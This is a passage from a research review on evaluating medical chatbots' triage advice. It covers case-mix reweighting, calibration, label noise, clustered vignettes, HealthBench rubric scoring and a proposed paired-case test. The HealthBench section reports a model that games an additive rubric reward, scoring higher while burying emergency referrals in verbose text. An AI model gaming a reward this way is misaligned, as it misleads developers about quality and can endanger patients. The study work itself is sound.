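Because accuracy depends on the mix of cases, a score from a balanced test has to be reweighted to the mix that real users bring, which contains far fewer emergencies. Researchers can multiply the accuracy at each level by that level's share of real questions and add the results. This can turn a close contest into a clear win. You and colleagues also asked their models to classify 453 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The last column but two in this table is an invented mix of real users:

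| Physicians' category | Share in the test | Invented real share | Jev correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 31% | 2% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Depends on a missing fact | 40% | 8% | 85.6% | 76.1% |
| Not an emergency | 30% | 90% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

On the test's own mix of cases, Jev was right 79.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.2%. On the invented mix, the figures would be 57.8% and 71.2%. Jev does worse because it put 61 of the 134 non-emergencies in the middle category, a mistake that lowers accuracy more when most people don't have an emergency.

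Cost-weighted error adds up a model's mistakes, weighting each by its seriousness. In the invented mix, 200 of every 10,000 people have an emergency. Jev would fail to send about nine of them to hospital immediately, and GPT-5.6 Sol about three. But GPT-5.6 Sol would also send about 200 people who clearly had no emergency, while Jev would send none. Leaving the middle category aside, GPT-5.6 Sol is better if a missed emergency is more than about 35 times as bad as a needless visit, and Jev is better below that ratio. These rates come from only eight missed emergencies and three needless referrals, so they illustrate the method but don't establish which model is better.

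A company could estimate how often each level occurs by having clinicians label a random sample of its users' conversations. Without that data, researchers can at least report accuracy for each level, so that readers can weight the levels themselves.

### What the reader believes

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues mention linguistic calibration, which means that a statement allows people to make calibrated predictions themselves. Researchers can measure this directly by asking a worried person, before and after the reply, "Of 1,000 people with these symptoms, how many have something dangerous?" and comparing the answers with the best available estimate.

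For small risks, ratios are more informative than differences. A reader who says 20 in 1,000 when the answer is 2 is off by less than two percentage points, but by a factor of ten. Averages can also mislead. If the right answer is 20 in 1,000 and half the readers say 0 while the other half say 40, the average is correct even though every reader is wrong. With an action threshold of 1%, half of them would stay at home when they should seek care. It is therefore worth reporting how many readers give estimates on the right side of the threshold, and what they say they would do that night.

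Measuring calibration requires cases with a known probability, readers assigned at random to different replies, and an answer scale that goes well below 1%. The scale in the French study of the word "possibly" did not go that low.

Researchers have mostly used language models or colleagues, in place of worried readers, to judge replies. For AcuityBench, two of the researchers independently judged which urgency level 132 replies conveyed. They agreed on 73.3%, even though both used the same written rules. GPT-4.1, which judged the rest of the replies, agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, or slightly more. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a researcher, but the comparison included no lay readers.

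When a model's conversational reply conveyed a different level of urgency from the one the model had chosen, the reply was the less urgent of the two 91% of the time. In emergencies, the replies often first suggested calling the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later.

### Who decides what was right?

Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians label each of 667 cases. On 217 cases, about a third, the physicians disagreed too much for a single label to be meaningful. Such disagreement was more common for messages patients posted on Reddit (37%) than for HealthBench conversations (17%). Excluding these cases makes a test fairer, but the remaining cases are clearer than the ones people really bring. The panel included no family doctors, who see more minor illness and might have recommended less urgent care.

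Another approach keeps the disagreement among physicians and compares it with the spread of a model's answers. Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model five times about every ambiguous case, and no model's spread closely matched the physicians'. The models' answers were usually more concentrated on one level. This is some evidence of overconfidence, but matching the physicians' spread wouldn't help a patient, who has little use for a chatbot that recommends hospital only three times out of five. A reply that explained which fact would settle the question would be more useful. GPT-5.4 seems able to write such replies. In 20 of the most disputed cases, a physician rated its explanations of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its chosen level in only ten.

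Occasional wrong labels matter much more when emergencies are rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model and scored it against imperfect labels. With 10% of 10,000 patients ill, a labeller that caught every illness but wrongly marked 10% of healthy people as ill would produce 1,900 positive labels. The perfect model would agree with 1,000 of them and appear to have missed 47% of the illnesses. (The abstract attributes this result to a 5% error rate, but the results section and the arithmetic support 10%.)

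The distortion is worse at the low emergency rates relevant to chatbots. If 2% of people have an emergency and cautious clinicians wrongly label 5% of the rest as emergencies, a perfect chatbot will appear to miss 71% of the labeled emergencies. Emergency labels are therefore worth checking a second time, especially in a test that uses the real mix of cases.

Guidelines make labels more consistent, but they are written for typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI depends too much on expert opinion and guidelines and too little on what happened to real patients. They say that opinion and guidelines can hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that treating human opinion as the truth in a test makes it hard to recognise a model that is better than the experts. Their argument is about treatment, but it applies to triage too.

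Judging advice by outcomes introduces hindsight bias. Suppose 100 people with chest pain each have a 2% chance of a heart attack, and anyone whose risk is above 1% should go to hospital. All 100 should go, and doctors find two heart attacks. If the advice is judged by outcomes, the other 98 visits count as over-triage, although the advice was right for everyone. A chatbot that told one of those 98 people to ignore the pain would be counted as correct. Early treatment can also prevent the event that would have shown the advice to be right.

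Outcomes are still the best check on probabilities, because a 2% risk of heart attack means that about two in 100 people with that risk will have one. For urgency levels, clinicians should judge the advice on what was known at the time, without learning what happened to the patient. In the Swiss hospital study, the final panel had read the discharge reports, and knowing that a patient had gone home well may have made the advice look safer.

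### Sixteen versions of one patient

The Mount Sinai team's 64 answers about emergencies were 16 answers to each of four vignettes, so they weren't independent. Statisticians describe how alike such answers are with the within-case correlation ρ, which is 0 if answers about the same case are no more alike than answers about different cases, and 1 if they are always identical. With k cases and m answers to each, the effective number of independent answers is

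k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, the 64 answers are equivalent to 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.9), or about 4.4, independent answers. The 95% confidence interval around the 52% miss rate would run from about 39% to 64% if all 64 answers were independent, but from roughly 5% to 98% with only 4.4.

The correlation of 0.9 is an illustration. The counts for the four vignettes (15, 13, 5 and 0 misses out of 16) suggest a correlation of about 0.6, which would make the 64 answers equivalent to about six independent ones, but four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation well. Adding more variants of the same vignettes would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.9, even a million variants of each vignette would be equivalent to only 4.44 independent answers, whereas 64 vignettes about different patients would give 64.

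Variants are still useful for finding out whether a detail, such as a friend's opinion, changes the advice, but they can't show how often a chatbot misses emergencies in general.

Researchers can allow for the clustering in their calculations, as did Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose interval for missed emergencies ran from 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating all 415 answers as independent would have given about 3% to 8%. You and colleagues repeatedly drew cases at random, keeping each case's stages together, and recalculated the scores. Jev's Brier score was 18.7% better than the score from giving all four actions equal probability, and the resulting interval ran from 4.9% to 31.1%.

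### What does HealthBench reward?

Developers use HealthBench to compare models and sometimes to train them, so what it rewards matters even though it doesn't measure calibration directly. Each conversation has its own criteria, worth positive or negative points. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

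The criteria penalise needless alarm in some cases. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reproduces part of the marking scheme for someone who feels nauseous every few hours and vomits whenever they try to eat. An answer gains 8 points for recommending emergency services or an immediate trip to hospital, and 9 for explaining that persistent nausea with an inability to eat or drink needs emergency treatment. It loses 6 for recommending emergency services without first asking for more context or identifying a red flag. An answer that did all three would still gain 11 points overall, so these criteria favour escalation.

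Other criteria penalise answers that don't say when to seek help. *OPD Before RL* (2026) includes a marking scheme for answers to a person whose neck hurts after too much time on the phone and who is fairly sure it isn't an emergency. The scheme deducts 5 points if the answer doesn't say to seek help for numbness or for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness.

HealthBench also rewards appropriate hedging. Under its guidance, words such as "possible" and "perhaps" count as expressions of uncertainty, and so does conditional advice. The criteria include whether the answer hedges about the wrong things or to the wrong degree. Answers also get credit for seeking missing information. But a grader can approve of "possible" without checking whether the reader takes it to mean 2% or 43%.

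The main weakness of HealthBench's scoring is that points are interchangeable, so a model can offset a failure on one criterion by meeting others. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar medical criteria from another collection, with the points added up in the same way. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

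The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the training reward changed. Naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Requiring related criteria to be met as a group, with a condition that cancels the whole group, reduced the damage, but the model still scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below its starting score.

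Grading criteria can also miss errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one medical error at a time into otherwise unchanged answers and had both versions graded. A marking scheme that always rated the original higher would score 1, and one that did no better than chance would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, and the most common result was a tie. HealthBench Professional, a successor based on clinicians' work, scored close to chance, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

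Farrow and colleagues found that the criteria often covered under-triage. When they added a criterion specifically for over-triage, it caught 86.4% of over-triage errors, but graders rarely know in advance which mistake to look for. Most of the clinicians who reviewed the inserted errors thought over-triage was unlikely to harm the patient. If the physicians who write marking schemes agree, they will naturally give it fewer points.

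AcuityBench reuses HealthBench conversations, gives each one an urgency level, and counts over-triage separately, which is a clear improvement for measuring alarm. But of the 250 HealthBench conversations with a single clear level, 188 were emergencies and only ten were suitable for home care. Its Reddit messages add another 43 home-care cases, so the full benchmark is better balanced than the HealthBench part.

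### A concrete test

A better test could start with 150 different stories, based on real messages and chosen to cover common complaints. Each story would have two versions that differ in one red flag. For example, a headache might build over an afternoon in one version and peak within a minute in the other. At least five clinicians, including family doctors, would label the right level of care for each version without seeing any chatbot's answer. The test would keep only pairs in which most of them agreed that the red flag changed the right level from home care to the emergency department.

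The pair is the unit to score:

| Advice without the red flag | Advice with the red flag | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Home care | Emergency department | None |
| Emergency department | Emergency department | Emergency cut-off too low, or red flag ignored |
| Home care | Home care | Emergency cut-off too high, or red flag ignored |
| Emergency department | Home care | Wrong ranking |

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would give the right advice in half of the individual cases, but never in both cases of a pair. With 150 independent stories, the margin of error would be at most about 8 percentage points. If a chatbot missed none of the 150 emergencies, its true miss rate on such cases would probably be below 2%. In a further set of pairs, the two cases could differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a friend's opinion, and the advice should be the same for both.

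The chatbot should be free to ask questions, with the patient's answers written in advance, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. Each story would come with a sheet of facts, such as "It came on over about four hours", and the patient would say "I don't know" to anything not on the sheet. Half of the pairs could mention the red flag in the opening message, to test whether the chatbot recognises it. The other half could have identical opening messages and reveal the red flag only if the chatbot asks, so a chatbot that never asks could not tell the two patients apart.

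The test should also count unnecessary questions. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it answered no at 36 of the 37 stages where something important was missing. It also answered no at 54 of the other 98 stages, where nothing important was missing.

Evaluators would then run each case in three formats, since format can affect the result. The chatbot would write a normal reply, choose from a list of levels that includes "today", and, in a separate conversation, state the probability of serious illness. If it chooses the right level but its written reply sounds less urgent, the fault is in the wording. If it recommends home care despite stating a probability well above the action threshold, the fault is in the decision. The reference probabilities would have to come from studies that followed similar patients, and for many complaints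 they would be wide ranges.

Finally, members of the public would read the conversations, seeing only one version of any story. Both before and after reading the chatbot's advice, they would estimate how many of 1,000 people in that situation have something dangerous and choose what to do that night. Twenty readers for each of the 300 versions would require 6,000 readings, which 1,500 people could provide by reading four unrelated stories each. A comparison group could read a good public health website instead of the chatbot's advice. Because the 20 readings of each reply would not be independent, the analysis would have to treat each story as a cluster.

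Written cases can't show whether a stated risk of 2 in 1,000 is correct. A company could instead ask users for permission to record the model's estimate without displaying it, then contact all of them a month later, including those who stayed at home. At a risk of 2 in 1,000, it would need replies from about 50,000 people to learn of 100 serious illnesses. Companies with millions of users could probably recruit that many. Getting answers from the people who became seriously ill would be harder, so the study would also need hospital and death records.
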